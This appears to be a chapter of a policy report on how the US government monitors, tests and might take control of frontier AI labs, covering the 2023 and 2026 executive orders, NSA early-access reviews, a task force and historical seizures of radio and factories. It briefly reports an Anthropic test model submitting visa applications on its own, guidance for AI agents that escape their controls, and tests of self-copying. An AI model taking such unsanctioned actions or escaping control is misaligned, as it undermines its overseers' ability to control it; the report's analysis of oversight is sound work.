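President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to give the government information about AI projects, but not access to the models. In section 4.2, the White House used the Defense Production Act to make the Commerce Department collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (roughly, a powerful general-purpose model with possible military or criminal uses). Each company had to report its current and planned training runs, who owned and held the weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own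 testing guidance, these included the results of any tests of whether the model could help to make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to train a model past the 10^26 threshold.

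At Stanford in early 2024, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said she wanted companies to tell her department every time they trained a new large language model, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn the US government* recorded. By the first anniversary of the executive order on AI, companies had sent in test results, training plans and details of their computing clusters, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

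Officials then tried to make the reports routine. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* announced a draft rule for developers and cloud companies. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would reply with further questions. The rule was still a draft when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

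The companies wrote these reports themselves, and officials had few ways to check them. But the reports covered routine details that the government would need for a takeover and could not get from a hacking test. The government gave up this source, its most useful one for such details, in 2025 and has since built up a different one.

In August 2024, under Biden, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let the government receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public reports on the tests and left out some frontier companies.

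Trump's officials were dismissive of these reviews at first. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, published in May 2026 as the administration was reviving the reviews. The administration had renegotiated the two agreements instead of dropping them, and on 5 May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

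CAISI's agreements also allow security agencies to take part in testing. The tests can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may join. These evaluators regularly give feedback through TRAINS, an interagency task force that has included the NSA since its launch in 2024. Developers also frequently supply versions of a model with weakened or no safeguards, because testers learn very little about what a thief could do with the weights if the model only refuses their requests.

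### Executive Order 14409

Claude Mythos probably prompted the White House to act. Anthropic found that the model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and it held back the public release while about 150 organisations and cyber defence specialists used a preview to start fixing them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes this as Anthropic's own decision. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that turned much the same arrangement into a government procedure, in which the government gets access first and officials have a say in who gets it next.

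Under Section 3 of the order, officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was superb at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the definition. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not find out how close its next model is to the threshold.

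The NSA director then decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order gives developers no way to appeal. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order's text supports him, but the NSA cannot easily benchmark a model without access to it. Before release, the agency needs the developer's cooperation to get that access. After release, it can buy access like any other customer.

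Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is likely to be covered while it is still developing the model, so conversations may begin well before there is anything to test. In the version published in the Federal Register, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which may in fact come much later than the release to partners.

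The order attaches conditions to that access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, disloyal insiders and intellectual property, but does not define the access itself. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned developers that it was still unclear, among other things, what they would have to hand over, how officials would treat trade secrets and weights, and who would receive the material. For anyone interested in government control, the lack of a definition is the biggest gap in the order. The NSA would end up with only test results and notes if it spent 30 days sending questions to a company's servers, but it could end up with a copy of the model if it had the weights on its own machines.

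The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere in the order Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that need better tools. No rule settles what happens if the two sides disagree about a partner.

Section 3 ends with a limit. Nothing in it authorizes a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

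### One model's route through the process

Suppose a lab finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March. The lab cooperates throughout, and the NSA uses the full 30 days.

| Step | What happens to Heron | Can the lab decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Early talks, February | The lab describes Heron and asks whether it is likely to be covered | Yes |
| Benchmark, early March | The NSA tests Heron's hacking ability | Yes, until Heron is on sale and the NSA can test it as a customer |
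| Determination, 10 March | The NSA director finds that Heron is a covered frontier model | No |
| Government access, 11 March to 9 April | Agencies test Heron and use it to look for flaws in their own systems | Yes |
| Choice of partners, during the same weeks | The lab and officials agree on a list of banks, utilities and security firms | Yes, and it can draw up its own list |
| Partner release, 10 April | The partners find and repair flaws | Yes, it can go straight to the public |
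| Public release, May | Anyone can buy access to Heron | The lab decides, as far as section 3 is concerned |

Formally, then, the lab has to accept only the label, which has no legal consequence under the order but could still matter outside it. A bank's lawyers might hesitate to approve buying a product that the NSA considers dangerous, and an official who wanted to restrict exports of Heron could cite the label as an existing finding.

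The draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, so Heron's partners might have waited until 9 June. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer", because labs could now comply without delaying a launch. But BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had delayed the order and then lost, since Trump signed practically the same document.

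Sacks has a point about the companies' schedules. Three months of early access is long enough for a competitor to catch up, while one month can overlap with a lab's own safety checks. But Cooksey seems closer to the truth about what the government gained. The benchmark, the NSA's role and the joint list of partners all remained, and an agency with hacking tests already prepared can learn most of what it wants in 30 days.

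### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework and would not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not, so the usual reason for withholding a document does not apply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, and Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reports that all three gave feedback on it. Sam Altman was in Washington in the last days before the deadline and had meetings planned with the treasury and commerce secretaries.

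A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text of the AI review framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. A start-up with a strong model would have to ask the government what the procedure was before deciding whether to follow it.

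Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes the opposite view, though the column concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. It argues that officials cannot certify a model as safe, and that these reviews instead give them a head start on what is coming, which is valuable for both attack and defence in cyberspace. A government would naturally keep that private. This is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since a published threshold would show foreign services which abilities the NSA worries about, but a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret, such as how long the NSA may keep a copy of a model.

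If the column is right about the purpose, the NSA judges whether each model is a dangerous hacking tool while also wanting such a tool for itself. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was already trying out versions of Mythos, using them to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA kept this access through special exceptions even while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, although parts of the agency briefly lost Mythos 5 during the export dispute that summer. Kosiba said that people would always check the models' output against the law. He did not say whether any developer had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

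The testing programme would not cover "all the models". In August the White House told developers that it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For safety, these are the models that most need testing before release. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of private computers, so a warning can only help before release. The exclusion makes more sense if officials mainly want access, because the NSA can download an open-weight model on the day it comes out and would lose only the head start. According to Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, the vetting would also cover only the top products of American developers.

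CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained in September that neither the companies nor the government has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. The best evidence on who takes part therefore comes from executives who choose to talk, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, the first model that OpenAI put in its own "critical" category for hacking ability. He called the process productive and stressed that it was voluntary. "But we of course did it," he told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

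Anthropic and Google probably take part, but this is inferred from their help in shaping the framework and their testing agreements with CAISI. Signing the White House accord of 29 September doesn't make a company a participant in the NSA's reviews, because auditors under the accord report to a committee of each company's own board. According to CNA, the companies agreed at the meeting on 3 December to aim for those committees to first meet by the end of January 2027.

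The security agencies are also collecting some information through incident reports. In the autumn, the NSA, CISA and CAISI's successor issued recommended practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their controls, and one of the steps is to notify the government, ExecutiveGov reports. A lab that follows this advice will tell officials about things that go wrong during training and testing, which reveals more about a project's internal work than a model's score on a hacking test does.

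### How voluntary the reviews are

Several lawyers saw the order as a step toward firmer federal oversight. Ropes & Gray wrote that it was voluntary in form but built "significant institutional architecture". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The firm advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Advice like this can make voluntary access routine. Once a company's launch schedule includes a month for the NSA, somebody has to argue for removing it, and take the blame if a criminal later uses the model to shut down a hospital.

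Government powers outside the order also put pressure on developers. In the same month, for example, an export directive restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the action against Anthropic together with the order, because the action could affect whether companies comply with the order. A developer that has just seen a competitor's product restricted has good reason to show officials its own model before release, whatever the order's wording.

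OpenAI's experience that summer also shows that officials were discussing what a company released, and to whom, before the framework existed. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users whom the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, which called the new reviews "nominally voluntary". In July, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration before moving ahead with a release, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The changes may have been trivial, or they may have concerned the model itself.

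The reply rests on the order's text, which contains no penalty for not participating, promises developers confidentiality, and rules out a licensing requirement. Sacks's 30 days also keep the burden of participation low, so companies may be joining because it suits them. The NSA can tell a lab about flaws the lab missed, and executives can cite the review when journalists ask whether a model is safe. Some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic have a further motive, because rules that a large company can absorb may hold back a small one. Companies with these motives would behave the same way as companies acting out of fear, and Altman's "of course" is consistent with either explanation.

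The order's ban on licensing is narrow. Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" should be read as authorizing a mandatory approval process, although Defense One described the order as explicitly prohibiting one. An official therefore can't cite section 3 as the basis for a licence, but Congress could still create one, and an agency could still use its existing powers, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt it had no real choice could not sue the government for breaking the order's promise.

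No leading American developer is known to have turned down a review and released a covered model anyway, so nobody can tell whether the government would accept a refusal or retaliate. Until that happens, Conner's phrase about "de facto" licensing goes further than the evidence. It is fairer to say that reviews are "expected" of the three or four biggest labs, and there's little sign that they are expected of anyone else. The accord also stopped short of a legal requirement. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text allows that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

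If a later president wanted to make the reviews compulsory, the NSA would already have most of what it needed: a benchmark, a threshold, staff who had tested several generations of models, and contacts in each lab who knew the routine. Through the lists of trusted partners, officials would also have practised choosing a model's users, which is one of the powers that make up partial legal control. They would still be short of people who could train a model. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, so the reviews may slowly fill part of that gap if the companies answer.

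### Cryptography papers, 1976 to 1989

The NSA has tried voluntary review of private research before. Until the 1970s it had little American competition in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical method. If banks and foreign governments adopted such systems, their messages would be harder for the NSA to read.

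The first response came in July 1977, when an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineers' association that its conferences and journals might be breaking arms export laws. Meyer wrote as a private member of the association, so the threat may not have been official. Stanford's lawyer advised two of Hellman's students not to present their papers that autumn, so Hellman, who had a permanent post, presented the work for them. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, which meant he could go to prison for discussing his own invention. Newspapers picked up the story, the university protested, and officials lifted the order within weeks.

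Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, decided he needed the researchers' consent. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980 with NSA participation. The group rejected compulsory review and in early 1981 recommended a voluntary system as an experiment. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at about the same time as submitting it to a journal. The agency would reply quickly and could ask the author to change a passage or hold the paper back, explaining why as far as secrecy allowed. A small advisory committee would hear disputes, but the author could still publish whatever the agency or the committee said. Davida, a member of the group, dissented from its report.

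Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which asked for changes in only a few. Many others never took part. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned a meeting of scientists that an angry public would demand laws if they did not cooperate. Congress passed no such law for cryptography papers, and the NSA ran its voluntary review for years without it becoming compulsory.

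The agency also tried offering money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors at MIT, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to. Adleman refused the agency's money and told the press.

The weakness of the review became clear in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented, was now at Xerox and had written a paper on fast encryption software. Xerox sent it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But the paper had already gone out to reviewers, and one of them passed it to a programmer named John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

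The NSA had more success in the mid-1970s with a single large firm, IBM, which was designing a cipher that became the national standard. IBM needed the government's approval and export licences. The NSA persuaded it that a short key of 56 bits was enough, which made it easier for a well-funded attacker to try every possible key. IBM's team had also discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method quiet for well over a decade, until academics published their own version. Early access gave the agency influence in this case because one company held the knowledge and wanted something from the government.

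The government had no such hold over academic cryptographers, who needed only a pencil, some colleagues and a modest computer. Researchers in Israel and Europe could publish whatever an American held back, and anyone who understood a paper had full access to its results. The government slowed the spread of strong encryption only through its legal power to restrict exports of encryption products, and it relaxed most of those limits around 2000 under pressure from the software industry.

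The leading AI labs are closer to IBM's position than to Hellman's. There are few of them, their models need enormous clusters, and a model can earn money for years without anyone outside the lab seeing its weights. An NSA review of their work is therefore more likely to last than the 1981 review was. Cryptography came up again at the December meeting, where officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. A lab whose model finds a way to break a common cipher faces the old question of whether to tell the NSA first. If it wanted to keep the discovery secret, it would only need to keep its own staff quiet.

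Open-weight models are the closest modern equivalent of the papers. Once a developer has posted one, foreign engineers can copy it, improve it and pass it on without asking anybody. The White House has left these models out of its reviews.

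## Readiness planning by military and intelligence bodies

Readiness planning means preparing orders, staff, sites and procedures for an emergency power that nobody has used yet. A test can show officials that a model is dangerous, but they still need to know who should act, under what order, and on whose computers the model should be running the next morning. Armed forces usually settle such questions before a crisis.

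No public document shows that an American agency has a plan to take over an AI developer. Several parts such a plan would need are public, though all of them also have ordinary uses.

### What a plan would contain

A plan would start by defining the events that trigger it. Obvious candidates are the theft of a model's weights, a model escaping its operators' control, a jump in models' hacking ability, and a war. Precise triggers soon go out of date because models improve every few months, but if the triggers are vague, officials will argue during the emergency about whether they have been met.

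Lawyers would draft the president's order in advance, leaving the date and company blank. Planners would choose an official to take charge and engineers to accompany them, and check that they all had security clearances. They would also identify a secure site with enough chips to run the model in case the company's data centre became unsafe.

The procedure for keeping the models running is probably the hardest part to write. If officials took control of a lab, its models would still be answering requests from hospitals, banks and the Pentagon. That service depends on software that spreads requests over thousands of chips, on passwords and digital keys, on a cloud company, and on engineers who know what caused past crashes. A sensible plan would keep nearly all of those engineers in their jobs while officials copied the weights, froze changes to the model and took over approving access. Training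 is more fragile because, although engineers regularly save a model's state, they can restart an interrupted run only if the code, the data and the cluster are intact and the people who understand them keep working.

| Part of a plan | What is public | What is only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | The NSA's threshold for hacking ability (the number is secret) and a planned system for reporting incidents | That either would set off a takeover |
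| Drafted orders | Presidents keep secret emergency orders ready for other crises | That any of them covers AI developers |
| Named staff | An order to start a reserve of outside AI specialists | That its members would help run a lab |
| Secure sites | An order to plan high-security computing centres | That the centres could train a leading model |
| Keeping models running | Orders to share models between agencies and to write methods for maintaining secure systems | That the methods would work without the developer's help |

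### Computing sites, a reserve and a Pentagon committee

In NSPM-11, the June memorandum, the White House told the president's science adviser and budget director to write a roadmap for government computing by 3 September 2026, working with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The roadmap should include high-security centres for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a test range for national security uses of AI. The quoted phrase leaves the centres' size open, and the memorandum doesn't describe the test range. It also doesn't require officials to publish the roadmap, and Congress would have to fund the roadmap's proposals.

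Two less prominent orders are more relevant to keeping models running. By 3 October the agencies had to begin setting up joint "data and model exchanges" that work across separate secure networks, so that one agency can use a model another has installed. They also had to submit standard methods for testing high-security AI systems and for their "sustainment", the military's term for keeping equipment working after delivery. An office able to maintain a model without the company that built it would have solved a small part of the midnight problem.

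The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but no order in the published text uses the term. The term may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may be used in the classified annex. If the annex uses it, the annex probably contains instructions for handling a failing or compromised model. Those instructions would be closer to a readiness plan than anything published, though they would most likely concern systems the agencies already use.

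The AI National Security Strategic Reserve, the pool of outside specialists, is still only an outline. Trump told the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, to "initiate efforts" to establish it by 3 October. The text doesn't specify the reserve's size or pay, or give anyone the power to call up its members. President Eisenhower created a similar program in 1956, the National Defense Executive Reserve, which trained business executives to take government jobs if a war came. It later fell into disuse. Unlike those executives, the AI specialists don't yet know what kind of job they would be training for.

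It is also unclear who at the Pentagon would take charge. Its AI office has become the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's website now names only two leaders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the battlefield-analysis platform, and that an anonymous source said several senior posts were vacant. Outsiders can't tell whether the office has a secret team or unfilled posts. If the source is right, the office is short of people for its existing work.

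US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the secretary of defence to set up a committee for longer-range planning on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its other members include the deputy chiefs of the armed services and the under secretaries for intelligence, research and purchasing.

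The committee must prepare a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. It must forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries might do with it, work out how commanders could override it, and estimate the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon will need. These duties concern the Pentagon's or an adversary's use of AI, not the direction of private developers. Someone planning a takeover would still want the same estimates of people and infrastructure.

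Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings and one report, so it may meet just three or four times before the report is due on 31 January 2027. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the plans. By law, the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which should show whether the committee did any serious work. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

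The same act requires the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security standards for AI systems and to apply them to contractors. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the standards must cover disloyal insiders and tampering, and officials must weigh them against any slowdown in development. These rules could change how a lab guards its models long before anyone invokes an emergency power.

### Emergency orders drafted in advance

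American presidents since Eisenhower have kept presidential emergency action documents on file. These include draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign within minutes. They began as part of the plan for governing after a Soviet nuclear attack.

The government has never released a presidential emergency action document. Outsiders know about these documents from budget requests, old files and memos about keeping them up to date. Those papers indicate that early versions would have let a president censor the news, detain people whom officials considered dangerous, and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. The set seems to have contained between 50 and 60 documents in the late 2010s. Records that the Brennan Center obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library show that officials reviewed the set after the attacks of September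 2001. At least one document under review concerned the president's wartime powers over communications networks.

An order for an AI lab would fit easily into such a collection of draft presidential orders. Agencies revise the documents from time to time, so somebody could add one without the public or most of Congress learning of it. No evidence shows that anyone has. A draft gives the president no new power, and a president who signs one still needs a statute or a constitutional argument behind it. But having a draft saves a few hours of writing and settles some arguments among government lawyers beforehand, which could matter a lot if foreign spies were already copying a model's weights.

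### The Super Intelligence Force and the September accord

On 4 October 2026, five days after six AI companies signed their safety accord, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It reports to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As AI czar, Clayton also handles domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), which is unusual for the head of the intelligence agencies.

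The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the personnel director whose office has to start the reserve of AI specialists. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter under which Vice President Vance and Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Michael's office also gives him a seat on the Pentagon's steering committee, so he is probably the government official best placed to connect the military's plans with the companies' safety problems.

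The charter gives the Force 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. It also raises the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The Force adopted the charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at the same meeting, members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, one part of which covers "model control and accountability". The phrase could mean government control of models or developers keeping control of them. The other two parts cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, which suggests the second meaning.

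Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned all AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

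The accord leaves the checks to each company. On 3 December, the companies and the task force set dates for the checks, CNA reported. Two government reports are due in the same few weeks.

| Date | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies | An internal team, an outside auditor, and an announced process for checking that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
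| 31 January 2027 | The six companies | Minimum standards for internal controls, and, as an aim, a first meeting of each board's committee |
| 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon | The steering committee's report to Congress |
| About 12 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force | Its report to Trump |

So far the Force looks much more like a way to coordinate self-regulation than preparation for control. Stan, citing a White House account, noted that its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the accord came out, Vance praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed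 to the risk-management models of that agency and the Federal Reserve as examples to follow. Some Democrats think the Force is too weak to protect anyone. A body preparing to run a lab would need its own engineers and secure computers, and nothing public suggests that this one has them.

The Pentagon's stated aims also seem to favor leaving the frontier labs private. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, speaks of a "great relationship" with the labs and wants to "harness" their commercial dominance. If he thinks private competition produces the best models, he has a reason not to take the labs over.

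The incident reports are the exception, because an intelligence chief could learn from them within hours that a lab had lost control of a model or that a spy had got in. Those are the events most likely to trigger a government takeover. If the February report leads to a law that makes notification compulsory, the government will have partial legal control over what a developer must disclose. The accord's auditors are less useful to a planner because they work for the companies. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run many of the models, are not among the six signers.

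### War games and AI 2027

Researchers have not yet been able to observe an American president deciding whether to take over an AI lab, so they simulate the decision with role-playing games. In one such game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects in each round, and facilitators decide the results. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from 43 games over four years. In these games, races between the teams made the world less stable, cybersecurity often proved critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of play. Governments and companies also struggled to reconcile their interests.

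These lessons are consistent with the idea that officials seek control after a shock. But they come from the facilitators' experience, not from controlled experiments that changed one event at a time, so nobody can use them to calculate how likely a president is to seize a lab after a theft. Such games also make control look easier than it is. A player can nationalize a company in one sentence, without having to compensate shareholders or deal with engineers resigning unless the facilitator raises those problems.

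*AI 2027* is the best-known written scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published it with four co-authors in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, month by month. The authors considered 2027 a plausible date for the main events, though some expected them later. The scenario includes no count of what players did in the exercises, so it is best read as a forecast informed by them.

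| Date in the story | What officials do | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly starts to contract directly with OpenBrain | The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract in June 2025, and announced deals with eight firms in May 2026 |
| February 2027 | After Chinese spies steal a model, officials discuss nationalization but settle for tighter security and put military and intelligence staff on the lab's security team | The government has offered security help to willing companies, and no public evidence shows its staff on a lab's team |
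| August 2027 | Defence officials make contingency plans, including taking computing power from weaker American labs for OpenBrain and attacking Chinese data centres | No such plan is public |
| October 2027 | After a leak about an unsafe model, a committee of company and government members takes over supervision | The accord's committees belong to the companies' own boards |

Most of these dates are still ahead, but the first forecast was too slow. The Pentagon bought AI earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, and from many more companies. The larger number of suppliers also affects the contingency plan. In the scenario, officials can help one obvious leader by taking chips from everyone else, whereas a real president would have to choose between several strong labs, most of which supply the Pentagon.

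The scenario may have been right about the order of events. In it, each new control follows a shock, and officials at first reject full nationalization because advisers warn that it would ruin the lab. The real restriction on Fable 5 also followed a specific alarm, and it was temporary. But one episode is weak evidence, and the security help in the June memorandum came although no theft of a leading model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

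### Naval radio, 1904 to 1920

Radio is a better test of what planning achieves, because the US Navy prepared for control, took it, and then tried to keep it. The Navy wanted to reach ships beyond the horizon, and private stations kept interfering with its signals. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of officials to decide who should run radio. The board recommended that the Navy operate the government's coastal stations and that a law put private stations under federal supervision. Roosevelt approved the plan. The Navy built up a chain of stations and trained its own operators, but Congress took eight years to pass a licensing law.

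Congress finally acted after the *Titanic* sank in April 1912. The Radio Act of that August required stations to hold licences and let the president, in war or "public peril or disaster", close any station or hand it to a government department if the owner was compensated. The Navy therefore had a legal basis for taking over stations more than four years before the United States entered the First World War.

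The Navy officers also got some practice. When war began in Europe in 1914, President Wilson had them censor radio messages to protect American neutrality. The Navy then took over a German-built station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, and another at Sayville, New York, the following summer. In May 1916 the Navy and the telephone company AT&T spent a weekend rehearsing wartime communications between Washington, the naval bases and a ship at sea.

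Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and Wilson ordered the takeover of radio stations the next day. The Navy absorbed 53 commercial stations and closed the 28 it had no use for. The government also ordered amateurs off the air. The takeover went quickly because the Navy had trained people, a statute and recent practice, and only had to add stations to a network it already ran.

The Navy found it harder to keep the radio stations than to take them over. During 1918 it bought Federal Telegraph's stations and patents, and 45 coastal stations from American Marconi, without asking Congress first. That December, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress for a permanent naval monopoly on radio. Amateurs and companies protested, many members of Congress disliked government ownership in peacetime, and a congressional committee shelved the bill in January 1919. The companies had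 their high-power stations back by March 1920.

The Navy then went back to influencing companies informally. Its officers had urged General Electric not to sell its best long-distance transmitters to Marconi's British-controlled business. In October 1919 General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America, which took over American Marconi. The new company limited foreign shareholding to 20% and let a government representative attend its board meetings. Admiral William Bullard, who had helped arrange the deal, became that representative.

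Thirteen years of preparation let the Navy take over radio stations in a day, but did not give it lasting ownership. Agencies could probably write a plan for an equally fast takeover of AI projects, but they could not carry it out today because none of them trains frontier models. The Navy, by contrast, had been running radio stations since before the 1904 report. Officials who seized an AI lab would depend on its staff from the first hour.

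### Factory seizures, 1941 to 1945

During the Second World War, the US Army took over factories that it didn't know how to run. In June 1941 a strike stopped work at North American Aviation in Inglewood, California, which made military aircraft. President Roosevelt ordered the War Department to seize the plant, and about 2,500 soldiers arrived with few procedures to follow. The strike collapsed, and the Army gave the plant back within a month.

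The War Department's lawyers and supply officers then turned its improvised seizure methods into a standard procedure. They prepared model orders, notices for the factory gate, letters to managers, and instructions for handling wages and accounts. They also chose officers who could lead a seizure and assigned them specialists in law, labour and finance. The department carried out nearly thirty seizures during the war, most of them because of labour disputes. Typically, an officer presented the president's order and asked the managers to keep running the plant. Most did, sometimes under protest, and the Army left once the dispute was over.

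The Army's plan is the clearest known example of a readiness plan for private companies, and it worked because it required so little. The officers wanted production to continue without redesigning the product. An order requiring an AI lab to keep a model available to the Pentagon during a dispute would be similar. But an order to train a more capable model on a new schedule would require cooperation that the Army rarely needed.

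The seizures went badly when managers refused to help. Soldiers took over stores and warehouses of the retailer Montgomery Ward in December 1944, and the company's leaders obstructed them for more than nine months. A federal judge ruled the seizure unlawful, an appeals court reversed the ruling, and the Army left before the Supreme Court could rule. (In 1952 the court did strike down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.) At S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery firm that defied a labour ruling in 1942, the Army brought in another manufacturer to run the plant. If an AI lab's managers refused in the same way, the only other firms able to run it would be its competitors.

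## Pressure on companies that refuse

When a company turns down a request, officials can first cancel its contracts, warn its customers away or hint at a new law. Governments rarely begin by seizing the company. The company is still formally free to refuse, but refusing may do it more harm than it can bear.

### Bargaining under a threat

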